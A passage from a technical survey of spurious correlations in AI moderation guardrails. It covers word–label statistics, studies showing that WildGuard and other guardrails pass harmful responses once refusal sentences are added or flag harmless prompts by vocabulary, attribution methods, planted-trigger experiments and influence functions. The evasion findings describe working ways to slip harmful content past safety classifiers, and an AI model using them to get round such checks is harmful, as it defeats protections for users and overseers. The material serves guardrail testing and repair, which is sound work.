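|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| how | 1,000 | safe (90%) | 0.59 | 0.053 | 4.0 | 25.3 |
| blackmail | 20 | harmful (100%) | 0.69 | 0.0014 | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| the | 8,000 | harmful (53%) | 0.06 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 5.4 |

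LMI and the significance test both rank "the" above "blackmail", even though its 53% share gives little reason for concern. The log version ranks "the" last. Computing all four measures takes very little computation, and a word that ranks high on several of them is a better suspect than one that tops a single list.

Collecting more data in the same way does not remove these links. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model in which the people who write the examples throw out a fraction r of those that combine a word with the "wrong" label, and write new ones. As the dataset grows, the share of examples containing the word that have its favoured label settles at 1/(2 − r), or 67% if r is 0.5. A larger dataset makes the link easier to detect with the significance test and easier for the model to learn in training.

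Gardner and colleagues also argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This is too strict for moderation, where some words, such as insults, are legitimate evidence. These words can also outrank the triggers. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) reports that the ten words with the highest PMI on CivilComments were all insults, and none named any of the eight identity groups on which such models are known to fail. Someone therefore has to read well past the top of the list and check the words against the content policy.

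### Question words in WildGuard's training data

In *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025) used LMI on the training prompts of WildGuard, the open guardrail described earlier. The five terms most tied to the safe label were the question mark, "I", "What", "How" and "can". Harmful prompts were more often commands, with verbs such as "write" and "create". The language models that wrote most of the prompts tended to phrase the two kinds this way. Neither form makes a prompt safe or harmful, since people often give chatbots harmless instructions, such as to write a birthday speech.

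To test whether guardrails react to the words themselves, the researchers took the 100 words most strongly tied to the harmful label and strung together between 1 and 100 of them at random. These strings contain no request, so a guardrail should pass them. WildGuard and Nvidia's NemoGuard generally flagged more of them as they got longer, and the increase was smaller for strings of random words. Adding words tied to the safe label to harmful prompts led both guardrails, especially NemoGuard, to pass more of those prompts.

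The meaningless strings show that words alone can make a guardrail label a text harmful. They are weaker evidence about ordinary messages, because users don't write this way and nobody trained the guardrails to handle such strings. A guardrail that flags a jumble of alarming words might still classify a coherent sentence by its meaning.

Tasawong and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the words in each prompt from six public benchmarks were tied to the safe label in WildGuard's training data, and what share to the harmful label. The table gives the average shares for safe prompts, along with WildGuard's precision (the share of flagged prompts that were harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts it flagged).

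| Source of the prompts | Words tied to "safe" | Words tied to "harmful" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | | |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% | 91.5% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% | 85.1% |
| ORBench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% | 99.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% | 91.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% | 95.8% |
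| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% | 99.0% |

On five of the six benchmarks, even the safe prompts contain more words tied to "harmful" than to "safe". The exception is XSTest, whose safe prompts look most like those in the training data, and WildGuard's precision is highest there. Tasawong and colleagues conclude that WildGuard wrongly flags safe prompts when their words differ from those it learned to associate with safety.

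The pattern is suggestive, but it depends heavily on XSTest. Across the six benchmarks, the correlation between precision and the share of words tied to "safe" is 0.62, but it drops to 0.20 without XSTest. Precision also depends on how many harmful prompts a benchmark contains and how difficult its safe prompts are. The safe prompts taken from ORBench are a set its makers selected for difficulty.

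XSTest also provides evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that WildGuard works like a keyword detector. The harmful prompts in XSTest have nearly the same mix of words as the safe ones, with 36.2% tied to "safe" and 13.5% tied to "harmful". WildGuard still caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts, with very few false positives. It could not have done this from these words alone, so it must rely a good deal on the rest of the prompt.

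### Subtracting the effect of the words

Tasawong and colleagues then tried to reduce WildGuard's reliance on these words without retraining it, using a technique called counterfactual inference. For each prompt, they shuffled the words, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, and ran WildGuard on the result. They treated its score on the shuffled prompt as an estimate of what the words contribute by themselves, and subtracted part of it from the original score:

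adjusted score = f(X) − α · λ · f(shuffled X)

Here f(X) is the guardrail's score for the prompt X before conversion to a probability. The weight λ depends on the share of the prompt's words that are tied to the label in question, and α sets the strength of the correction. (Shuffling is not a counterfactual edit in the sense used so far, because it does not preserve the correct label.)

For example, suppose that scores above 0 count as harmful, α is 1, and a harmless request to write a crime story scores 0.6. It scores 2.5 when shuffled because it contains many words tied to "harmful". If λ is 0.3, the adjusted score is 0.6 − 0.3 × 2.5 = −0.15, and the request passes. A harmful prompt might score 4.0 in its original order and 2.5 when shuffled. This gives an adjusted score of 3.25, so WildGuard still flags it.

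The averages over the six benchmarks show what happens as the correction for words tied to "harmful" gets stronger.

| α | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 69.2% | 93.6% | 79.6% |
| 0.4 | 71.5% | 92.2% | 80.5% |
| 0.8 | 73.9% | 89.1% | 80.8% |
| 1.0 | 75.0% | 86.3% | 80.2% |

At full strength, the correction lowers the share of flagged prompts that are safe from about 31% to 25%, but raises the share of harmful prompts that WildGuard misses from 6.4% to 13.7%. F1, which combines precision and recall, barely changes. Correcting for words tied to "safe" instead raises recall to 95.0% and lowers precision to 65.1%.

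The technique mostly trades false positives for false negatives, probably because many of the words are useful evidence as well as triggers, and subtraction removes both effects. It also requires running the guardrail twice on every prompt. A service that gets many complaints about false positives might accept α = 0.4, where the loss of recall is small. Tasawong and colleagues recommend addressing the problem in training instead, with more varied data and methods that focus on a prompt's intent.

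### Refusals of harmful prompts

Tasawong and colleagues tested only how guardrails judge prompts. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examines how guardrails judge responses, and is probably the clearest case so far of a count in training data that predicted what a guardrail relies on. The researchers began with WildGuardMix and GR-Train, two training datasets that record both whether a response is harmful and whether it is a refusal. GR-Train was used to train a family of guardrails called GuardReasoner. The researchers counted the responses to harmful prompts.

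| Type of response | Label | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal | harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance | unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance | harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

All 10,651 refusals in WildGuardMix have the label "unharmful" because of how Rao and colleagues built the dataset. They sent each of their generated prompts to several language models with an instruction either to refuse or to comply, and used GPT-4's labels to re-sort responses that did not come out as intended. A model instructed to refuse normally refuses and adds nothing else. The process therefore produced many clean refusals and harmful answers, but no responses that contain both a refusal and harmful content.

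Refusals are tied to the unharmful label far more strongly than any word in the earlier example. In WildGuardMix, about 61% of the responses to harmful prompts are unharmful. Refusals make up half of these responses, and all of them are unharmful. This gives a PMI of log(1/0.61) = 0.50 and an LMI of 0.25, nearly five times the LMI of "how".

Feng and colleagues suspected that guardrails had learned to treat refusal language as a sign that a response is safe, whatever else it contains. They took harmful responses from two test sets and added three different refusals to each, one at a time. They left everything else unchanged, so the correct verdict was still "harmful". The failure rate is the share of all harmful responses for which at least one of the three refusals changed the verdict from harmful to safe. To check whether guardrails react to refusals or to any added sentence, they repeated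 the test with three neutral sentences, such as a fact about geography.

The table shows the results for nine guardrails on the harmful responses in WildGuardTest.

| Guardrail | Training data | With refusal language | With neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
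| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard's figure is worse than it looks. Only responses that a guardrail catches in the first place can count as failures, and WildGuard caught just 67.4% of the harmful responses before anyone changed them. Refusal language therefore cost it more than half of its correct detections. For some of the others, the gap to the neutral sentences is small. In a test with 282 harmful responses, the 2.1-point gaps for the larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models amount to about six responses each. (Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which also makes Qwen3Guard.)

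Smaller guardrails generally did worse than larger ones of the same family, by an average of 6 to 7 percentage points across both test sets. The problem also occurred with more than one placement and phrasing of the refusal, so blocking a particular sentence would not help.

Five of the guardrails also classify whether a response is a refusal, and these classifications show that mistaking the altered response for a real refusal explains only some of the errors. When refusal language changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to safe, WildGuard also switched to calling the response a refusal in 62% of cases. For the larger Qwen3Guard, the figure was 19%. In the remaining cases, the guardrail still classified the response as complying with the request but judged it safe.

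The two guardrails with almost no gap were both trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2 includes 5,200 generated safe responses of many kinds, such as ones that offer other help, explain the possible harm or change the subject, so refusal language is no longer the main thing that safe responses have in common. This could plausibly explain the better results, but the guardrails also differ in their underlying models and in many other ways. Training the same model with and without the generated responses would test this explanation.

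Adding safe responses does not remove the link between refusals and the label "unharmful" either. If Rao and colleagues added 5,200 safe responses without refusals to WildGuardMix, the PMI of refusals would fall only from 0.50 to 0.38, and every refusal would still be labeled "unharmful". Adding harmful responses that contain refusal language would break the link directly. Varying the responses also does not address triggers in prompts. NemoGuard, which reacted strongly to words tied to "safe" in the study by Tasawong and colleagues, was also trained on Aegis2.

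The counts predicted the direction of the shift in verdicts but not its size. By both PMI and LMI, refusals are more strongly linked to the unharmful label in GR-Train (0.64 and 0.29) than in WildGuardMix (0.50 and 0.25), yet the GuardReasoner models' verdicts shifted much less than WildGuard's. The 114 counterexamples in GR-Train may have helped, or it may have helped that GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, but counting can't distinguish between these explanations.

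### Switching off the parts responsible

Feng and colleagues also found a way to repair the guardrails without retraining them. A language model contains many small components, including attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and neurons, which respond to particular patterns. The researchers gave each component an on-off switch and kept the rest of the model fixed. An optimisation procedure set the switches so that the components left on would reproduce the guardrail's correct verdicts and those turned off would reproduce its mistaken ones. A penalty kept the number of disabled components small.

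For most guardrails, the repair used 300 examples in which refusal language had changed the verdict, plus 150 ordinary refusals and compliant responses to preserve normal behaviour. It took a few hours on one graphics processor. The researchers then permanently removed the switched-off components, so the repair doesn't slow the guardrail down. The share of components removed ranged from 0.7% for the larger Qwen3Guard to 8.6% for WildGuard.

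The repair cut the average failure rate of seven guardrails on WildGuardTest from 16.39% to 3.44%, and WildGuard's own rate from 37.7% to 2.9%. The two guardrails with Aegis2 data were left out because they had little to fix. Failure rates also dropped sharply when the refusal language was in places the optimisation had not covered. On another dataset, BeaverTails, the average fell from 17.0% to 4.0%. GuardReasoner 1B improved least and still failed on 11.7% of the harmful responses in WildGuardTest.

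The repaired guardrails flag more harmless responses. On unaltered responses, the average F1 for detecting harm barely changed, from 75.3% to 75.0%, but recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, so precision must have fallen. The reported figures imply that it fell from about 87% to 81% for WildGuard and from about 70% to 56% for Llama Guard 3 1B.

The repair may work partly by making the guardrail quicker to flag everything, which would make its "harmful" verdicts harder to overturn with refusal language or anything else. Comparing the repaired guardrail with the original set to a lower flagging threshold would show how much of the improvement comes from this. It probably doesn't explain all of the improvement, since WildGuard's failure rate fell by more than 90% while its precision fell by about six points.

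The guardrails still recognised 96.9% of real refusals on average, down from 98.9%. The results depended heavily on which components were switched off. Switching off only neurons in WildGuard reduced its failure rate to zero but lowered its F1 from 75.9% to 41.6%. Switching off only attention heads preserved F1 but left a failure rate of 16.0%.

The repair works only for someone who has the guardrail's weights and already knows the trigger. Here, the trigger came from the counts in the training data.

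### Limits of counting

Outsiders often can't do this counting because companies keep their training data secret. Of the 11 moderation tools that Rao and colleagues compared in 2024, only three had public training data. Feng and colleagues showed that Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard react to refusal language, but couldn't trace the reaction to its source because the training data for both guardrails is undisclosed. Outsiders can still run a guardrail on a large public set of messages and calculate the LMI between words and its verdicts instead of its training labels. They can also scan the model's whole vocabulary for words that shift the verdict, which needs no training data. Even a company with full access to its own data may miss some links, because the pre-trained model underneath the guardrail can bring in associations from text the company never saw.

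Counting also misses any pattern longer than the unit counted. "Kill" and "process" are each fairly weak evidence, but together they usually indicate a software problem. Counting pairs of words would catch this, but a vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million pairs, and many will match a label by chance. If half of all prompts are harmful, a pair that occurs in only five prompts has a 1 in 32 chance of occurring only in harmful ones. Data-mining tools such as PREMISE handle combinations better; *What's the Difference?* (2025) compares several of them with plain counting and with language models. *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction* (2022) learns a grammar from the dataset to find sentence patterns as well as words, but the method is too slow for datasets with long sentence pairs.

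A newer approach counts concepts instead of words. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) run each text through a language model and use a sparse autoencoder to record which of about 61,000 concepts appear in it. They then calculate a version of PMI for every pair of concepts and keep the strongly linked pairs whose descriptions are largely unrelated. To test this, they hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. Their method recovered the combinations, while a language model asked to look for correlations often missed them.

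On 5,000 comments from CivilComments, the method linked offensive language to race, gender and religion. These links matter for moderation, and a list of insults does not contain them. But the company that made the autoencoder removed many of the concepts related to harmful content before releasing it, which makes it less suited to moderation.

The most basic limit is that counts cannot show whether the model uses a word. When Gardner and colleagues gave models single words as input, words with a high z for a label raised the predicted probability of that label by 8 to 15 percentage points more than words with a low z. On another dataset, the difference was only 2 points. These are averages, and Ravuru and Srivastava found that their models did not use some strong correlations in the training data at all.

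## Scoring the words in a message

One way to find out whether a model uses a word is to estimate how much the word contributed to the model's decisions on individual messages. This estimate is called an attribution score. Different methods of calculating it can disagree badly about the same message. In one film review, for example, four common methods variously ranked the word "eastwood" highest, lowest and somewhere in the middle.

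### Deleting words

The simplest method deletes one word and runs the model again:

sᵢ = p(harmful | x) − p(harmful | x without word i)

Here x is the message and p is the model's probability that it is harmful. A positive score means the word pushed the verdict towards "harmful", and a negative score means it pushed the verdict towards "safe". Suppose a model gives "What spray will kill weeds but not roses?" a probability of 0.71, and 0.19 without the word "kill". Then "kill" scores 0.52. Scoring a 20-word message takes 21 runs of the model and requires no access to its internals. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) uses this method to find toxic words in text written by language models, removing or masking one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and checking how far a toxicity classifier's score falls.

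Deletion fails when either of two words is enough for the verdict. If a message scores 0.95 with both words, 0.93 with either one alone and 0.10 with neither, each word gets a deletion score of only 0.02, even though the two together account for 0.85 of the message's score.

Deleting a word also leaves a broken sentence ("What spray will weeds but not roses?"), which may itself change the model's output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore requires the model to have seen similarly altered texts in training for a score to be faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model does. Replacing the word with a blank token helps only if the training data contained such blanks.

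### Gradients

Each token in a message has its own embedding inside the model. The gradient measures how fast the model's output f would change if the numbers in that embedding changed slightly:

gᵢ = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

The gradient gᵢ has as many numbers as the embedding xᵢ, so it has to be reduced to one. A common choice is its length, ‖gᵢ‖, the square root of the sum of the squares. The length measures how sensitive the verdict is to a word, but not in which direction the word pushes it. The method takes very little compute because a single backward pass through the model gives the gradients for all the words.

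Gradient times input multiplies each number in the gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the results:

sᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ

This score can be positive or negative. It estimates how much the output would fall if the word's embedding were all zeros, and would be exact if the model were linear.

Gradients describe only tiny changes. When a model is already certain, a tiny change to even the decisive word can make almost no difference. Integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline b, such as a message made of blank tokens, and moving to the real message in m small steps. It averages the gradients along the way:

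sᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, calculated at b + (k/m)(x − b) for k = 1 to m

With enough steps, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), a property that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls completeness. Even then, the method can divide this total wrongly among the words.

### Removing many words at random

LIME makes hundreds or thousands of copies of a message, removes a random set of words from each, and runs the model on all of them. It then looks for the simple additive formula that best predicts the results, by choosing the weights w that minimise

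Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − w₀ − Σᵢ wᵢzᵢ)²

where zᵢ is 1 if copy z still contains word i and 0 if it does not. The factor π(z) gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The score of word i is its weight wᵢ.

Because some copies lack both of the words in the earlier example, LIME can detect an effect that deleting one word at a time misses. If all four combinations of the two words are equally common and have equal weight, each word gets a score of 0.425 instead of 0.02. SHAP, a related method, averages the effect of adding a word over different combinations of the other words, and gives the same scores here. According to *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), researchers have rarely used SHAP on language-model classifiers because it needs so many runs.

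### When the guardrail is a language model

All these methods need a number to explain, but a guardrail that is a language model writes its verdict as text. Before it writes each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. One can therefore compare the probabilities of the two possible verdicts:

f(x) = log p("unsafe" | x) − log p("safe" | x)

If the guardrail chooses between only these two tokens, this is the log-odds of the verdict "unsafe". *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) turned GPT-2 into a classifier this way. Log-odds are more informative than probabilities when the probability is close to 0 or 1. For example, if deleting a word lowers the probability of "unsafe" only from 0.999 to 0.99, the log-odds fall from 6.9 to 4.6. If a company's guardrail returns only the verdict, gradients are unavailable, and deletion can show only which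 words flip the verdict when removed.

*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives some reason to expect that single words matter in these guardrails. In its tests of guardrails that read from left to right and then write a verdict, the unsafe score often jumped when a short suspicious fragment appeared.

Guardrails such as GuardReasoner write out their reasoning before the verdict, which makes a word's effect harder to define. Suppose the reasoning about the weed question contains the sentence "The user wants to kill something, so this is harmful." If we delete "kill" from the message but keep the reasoning, the verdict will probably stay the same, because the reasoning still contains the conclusion. "Kill" then scores near zero although it caused the error. Letting the guardrail reason again after each deletion captures the whole effect, but its reasoning varies from run to run, so each deletion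 needs several attempts. A 30-word message has 31 versions, including the original, so ten attempts per version means generating 310 pieces of reasoning.

*DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) studies refusals by reasoning models. It masks each word of a harmful prompt while keeping the model's reasoning fixed, and scores the word by how much the average log-probability of the refusal's tokens changes. The highest-scoring words become suspected triggers. This method is fast, but it misses any effect a word has by changing the reasoning. The score also ignores the direction of the change, so a word that discourages refusal can rank as high as one that encourages it.

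A third option is to follow the contributions back through each reasoning step to the prompt, as *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) does. This method was tested in two sets of deletion tests with 40 comparisons each. It beat direct attribution in every comparison, by an average of 11% in one set and 16% in the other. The tasks included question answering and mathematics, but the method still needs testing on guardrails.

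Reading GuardReasoner's written reasoning is not a safe substitute for scoring the words, because *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) points out that the reasoning is not guaranteed to be faithful. A newer guardrail, LR-Guard, avoids part of the problem by giving its verdict without writing any reasoning, so there is again a single number to score. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports that LR-Guard runs 19.4 times as fast as the reasoning guardrail it learned from. LR-Guard can also explain a verdict on request, but its training rewards explanations that resemble the older guardrail's, so they may not give LR-Guard's own reasons.

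### From scores to a list of suspects

The scores for one message explain only the verdict on that message. To find a trigger, a team scores every false positive, notes the highest-scoring word in each, and counts how often each word scores highest. It then does the same for harmless messages that the model correctly passed. The table shows invented deletion scores for four harmless messages, with a threshold of 0.5.

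| Message | Probability of "harmful" | Verdict | Top word | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I kill a frozen Python process? | 0.82 | harmful | kill | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| What spray will kill weeds but not roses? | 0.71 | harmful | kill | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Is the old bomb shelter open on Sundays? | 0.66 | harmful | bomb | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Did last night's frost kill your tomatoes? | 0.38 | safe | kill | 0.07 | 0.31 |

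"Kill" scores highest in two of the three false positives, so it is the most likely cause of the errors. It also scores highest in the message about tomatoes, where the model relies on it without making an error.

With more messages, we can compare rates. Suppose "kill" is the top-scoring word in 90 of 500 false positives (18%) and in 100 of 5,000 correctly passed messages (2%). The rate is nine times as high among the false positives, so "kill" is a strong candidate for a cause of the errors. If "I" is the top-scoring word in 8% of both groups, it probably has little to do with the errors.

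Words like "I" can come top because of the scoring method, which always ranks some word first, even when the model relies on none in particular. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on meaningless strings with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so no word or position should have come top more often than any other. But all six scoring methods they tested, including LIME and integrated gradients, systematically favoured some words or positions. The plain gradient usually had the strongest bias towards certain positions.

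Instead of counting top places, a team can average each word's score over all the messages that contain it. As with PMI, a rare word can then rank high by chance. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (2021) averages attention scores, which measure how much a model draws on each word, and subtracts a penalty of λ / log(1 + c) from each average. Here c is the number of times the word occurs, and λ sets the size of the penalty. A word that occurs once loses 1.44λ, while one that occurs 100 times loses 0.22λ.

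*Dynamic Evaluation for Oversensitivity in LLMs* (2025) pooled token scores in a similar way for harmless prompts that chatbots refused. Models from the same family often reacted to similar tokens, and tokens related to theft or insults ranked high across families. One of the top tokens for Qwen and Gemma models was "ians", which is only a word ending, so a team should combine the scores of the tokens in each word before counting.

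For false negatives, the words with the most negative scores are the most likely to have misled the model. It also helps to delete whole phrases or sentences. For example, deleting one word from the kind of refusal that misled WildGuard leaves a sentence that still reads as a refusal.

The list will also contain words that are legitimate evidence of harm, and separating them from the misleading ones takes outside information. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) notes that earlier methods needed either human-labelled examples of both kinds of word or several datasets for the same task. Skipping this step can make a model less safe. In *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), making Llama 2 pay less attention to suspected trigger words raised the share of safe prompts it answered from 94.0% to 96.8%, but also raised the share of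 unsafe prompts it answered from 39% to 50%.

### Word scores on a toxicity model

Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, applied SHAP and integrated gradients to a RoBERTa model that they had trained on 20,000 comments from CivilComments. The model was right about 94% of 4,000 test comments, with 118 false positives and 120 false negatives. (They describe these errors as balanced, but the model flagged 3% of the non-toxic comments and missed 38% of the toxic ones.)

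In some false positives, SHAP attributed the prediction mostly to a single swear word or political term that did not make the comment toxic. Dhara and Sheth call this lexical over-attribution. Integrated gradients spread the attribution over more words, including ones that matter only in context.

The finding fits what other researchers have found about toxicity models, but the evidence is a handful of selected comments. SHAP scores were also concentrated on a few words, mostly insults, in comments the model correctly flagged, so concentration alone doesn't indicate an error. Counting the top words in all 118 false positives would have shown whether the same words recurred.

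### Testing the methods with planted triggers

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021, revised 2022) tested scoring methods on models with known triggers by planting the triggers in three datasets. Two contained film reviews, and the third contained Wikipedia comments, of which 9% were toxic.

The researchers invented tokens that did not occur in the data, such as "#0" and "#1". They copied random examples, inserted the tokens at random positions, and changed each label to whatever the tokens dictated. These examples made each dataset 20% larger. There were three kinds of trigger:

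- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the last two, they also scattered single tokens through the ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that one token alone predicted nothing.

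They then trained one model on the altered data and another on the original data, and tested both on new examples that all contained the trigger. The model trained on altered data was right at least 99.7% of the time, while the other was right 50% of the time, which is chance. This confirmed that the first model used the planted tokens. Its accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 points on average.

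Finally, each method ranked the tokens in every test example. Bastings and colleagues measured the results in two ways:

precision at k = average of (planted tokens among the top k) / k

mean rank = average number of top tokens needed to include all the planted ones

Here k is the number of planted tokens, 1 for the single token and 2 for the others. A perfect method has a precision of 100% and a mean rank equal to k.

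The table shows precision on the toxicity data for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of model that reads text word by word. The integrated gradients results use 1,000 steps.

| Method | BERT: single | BERT: context | BERT: pair | LSTM: single | LSTM: context | LSTM: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 99% | 99% | 100% | 37% | 54% | 56% |
| Gradient, mean | 41% | 45% | 44% | 59% | 48% | 60% |
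| Gradient times input | 41% | 43% | 47% | 100% | 68% | 88% |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline, log-odds | 41% | 43% | 47% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Integrated gradients, blank-token baseline, log-odds | 70% | 50% | 47% | 100% | 71% | 78% |
| Integrated gradients, blank-token baseline, probability | 28% | 29% | 29% | 100% | 64% | 62% |
| LIME, 100 copies | 67% | 54% | 51% | 93% | 58% | 59% |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 100% | 59% | 78% | 100% | 85% | 66% |

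The length of the gradient was the best method for BERT but among the worst for the LSTM. It also did very well for BERT on the film reviews, with a precision of at least 96% in five of six tests and 87% in the other. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's architecture makes its gradients less noisy.

Small details changed the ranking of the methods. Averaging the numbers in BERT's gradient instead of taking its length cut the precision from 99% to 41%, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Integrated gradients fell from 70% to 28% on the single token when used to explain the probability instead of the log-odds. More steps made little difference to integrated gradients, but LIME improved a lot between 100 and 1,000 copies. LIME also generally did better with a blank token that appeared in BERT's fine-tuning data than with one that didn't, which fits the condition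 that a model should have been trained on similarly altered texts.

With 3,000 copies, LIME always found BERT's single token, but its mean rank for the token in context was 77. It usually ranked one of the trigger's two tokens near the top and the other far lower, so a person reading the top few words would have seen only half of the trigger.

Bastings and colleagues did not test plain deletion, and each result comes from a single training run. Their planted tokens completely determine the label, while a real trigger only influences it. The study therefore doesn't show which method is best for today's guardrails, but a team can repeat the procedure on a copy of its own guardrail.

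### Tests on newer models

Eshuijs and colleagues used a more realistic trigger. They inserted one actor's name into some positive film reviews and another's into some negative ones, altering 0.3% of the training reviews. When they inserted the name associated with the opposite sentiment into test reviews, the accuracy of their GPT-2 classifier fell by an average of 33 percentage points. So a trigger can greatly reduce accuracy even if it is very rare in the training data.

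The researchers then checked how well different scores separated the planted name from random names. LIME did better than integrated gradients. A new method, which takes its scores from the attention heads that push the model towards a label, matched LIME overall and separated the names by a wider margin. It needed one run of the model per review, compared with 3,000 for LIME. But it requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on names.

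Islam and Surdeanu tested LIME and SHAP on classifiers that label prompts. They asked GPT-4o-mini which words justified each prompt's label, then measured how well each method recovered those words. With WildGuardMix for both training and testing, LIME reached an F1 of 33% on the larger classifier and SHAP reached 40%. Their own guardrail, LEG, which they trained to pick out such words, reached 76%.

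These figures are weak evidence of how well a method finds triggers, because they measure agreement with a sensible justification. A method that correctly gives a trigger a high score loses points.

Islam and Surdeanu also tested which words LEG uses by masking the three it was most confident were unsafe and running it again. The larger version's F1 fell from 88% to 38% on Aegis2, but only from 88% to 78% on WildGuardMix, so LEG must also use other words for many of its verdicts there. Masking three random words would show how much of each drop comes from damage to the prompt.

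Researchers call this a test of comprehensiveness. A test of sufficiency instead keeps only the top words. Kamp and colleagues found that neither test revealed the plain gradient's strong bias on their random strings, because removing words makes no difference to a model that has learned nothing.

### Triggers that nobody is looking for

Unlike Bastings and colleagues, a team with a new guardrail usually doesn't know which tokens to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class, so the model learned to rely on it.

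The researchers compared each method's heat map with an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal, where a score of 1 means the two are identical. On hand X-rays with the tag, four gradient methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81, so they could find a visible signal when it was present. But the same methods scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for a normal model that did not use the tag, so someone who suspected the tag could see apparent confirmation even if the suspicion was wrong. The methods struggled with the blurred background even when the researchers knew about it.

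Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings for a model that relied on such a signal.

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
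| None | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people more doubtful of the model, but no unwarned group clearly rejected it. Among the warned groups, only the one shown the importance of named concepts clearly rejected it, and that method requires somebody to name the right concept first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations.

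Moderation teams have an advantage over these participants, because words are easier to count than patterns in heat maps. A count of top words can reveal a trigger nobody suspected. However, real triggers are usually ordinary words, so a reader can miss them in a list more easily than a planted token like "#0".

The trigger must also occur often enough in the errors. A word that causes 1% of false positives would score highest in only about one of the 118 that Dhara and Sheth had. In a set of 500, it would score highest in about five, but many other words would do the same by chance. Someone who already suspects a word can test it more efficiently by collecting a few hundred harmless messages that contain it and scoring those.

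## Tracing wrong verdicts to training examples

A word score can show that "kill" made a model flag a gardening question, but not where the model learned to do so. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a verdict. Someone can then read the most influential examples and correct or remove the bad ones. The method works well for finding wrong labels but less well for finding triggers, because an example can be influential for several reasons at once. It also takes a lot of compute to run on large models.

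### The formula

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it from the training data, retrain the model and see how the verdict changes. With 50,000 training examples, this means retraining 50,000 times. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that estimates the result from a single trained model:

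influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training example, t is the message with the wrong verdict, and L is the loss, which for t is calculated with the correct label. The gradient ∇L measures how the loss changes with the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The Hessian H is a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around the trained model.

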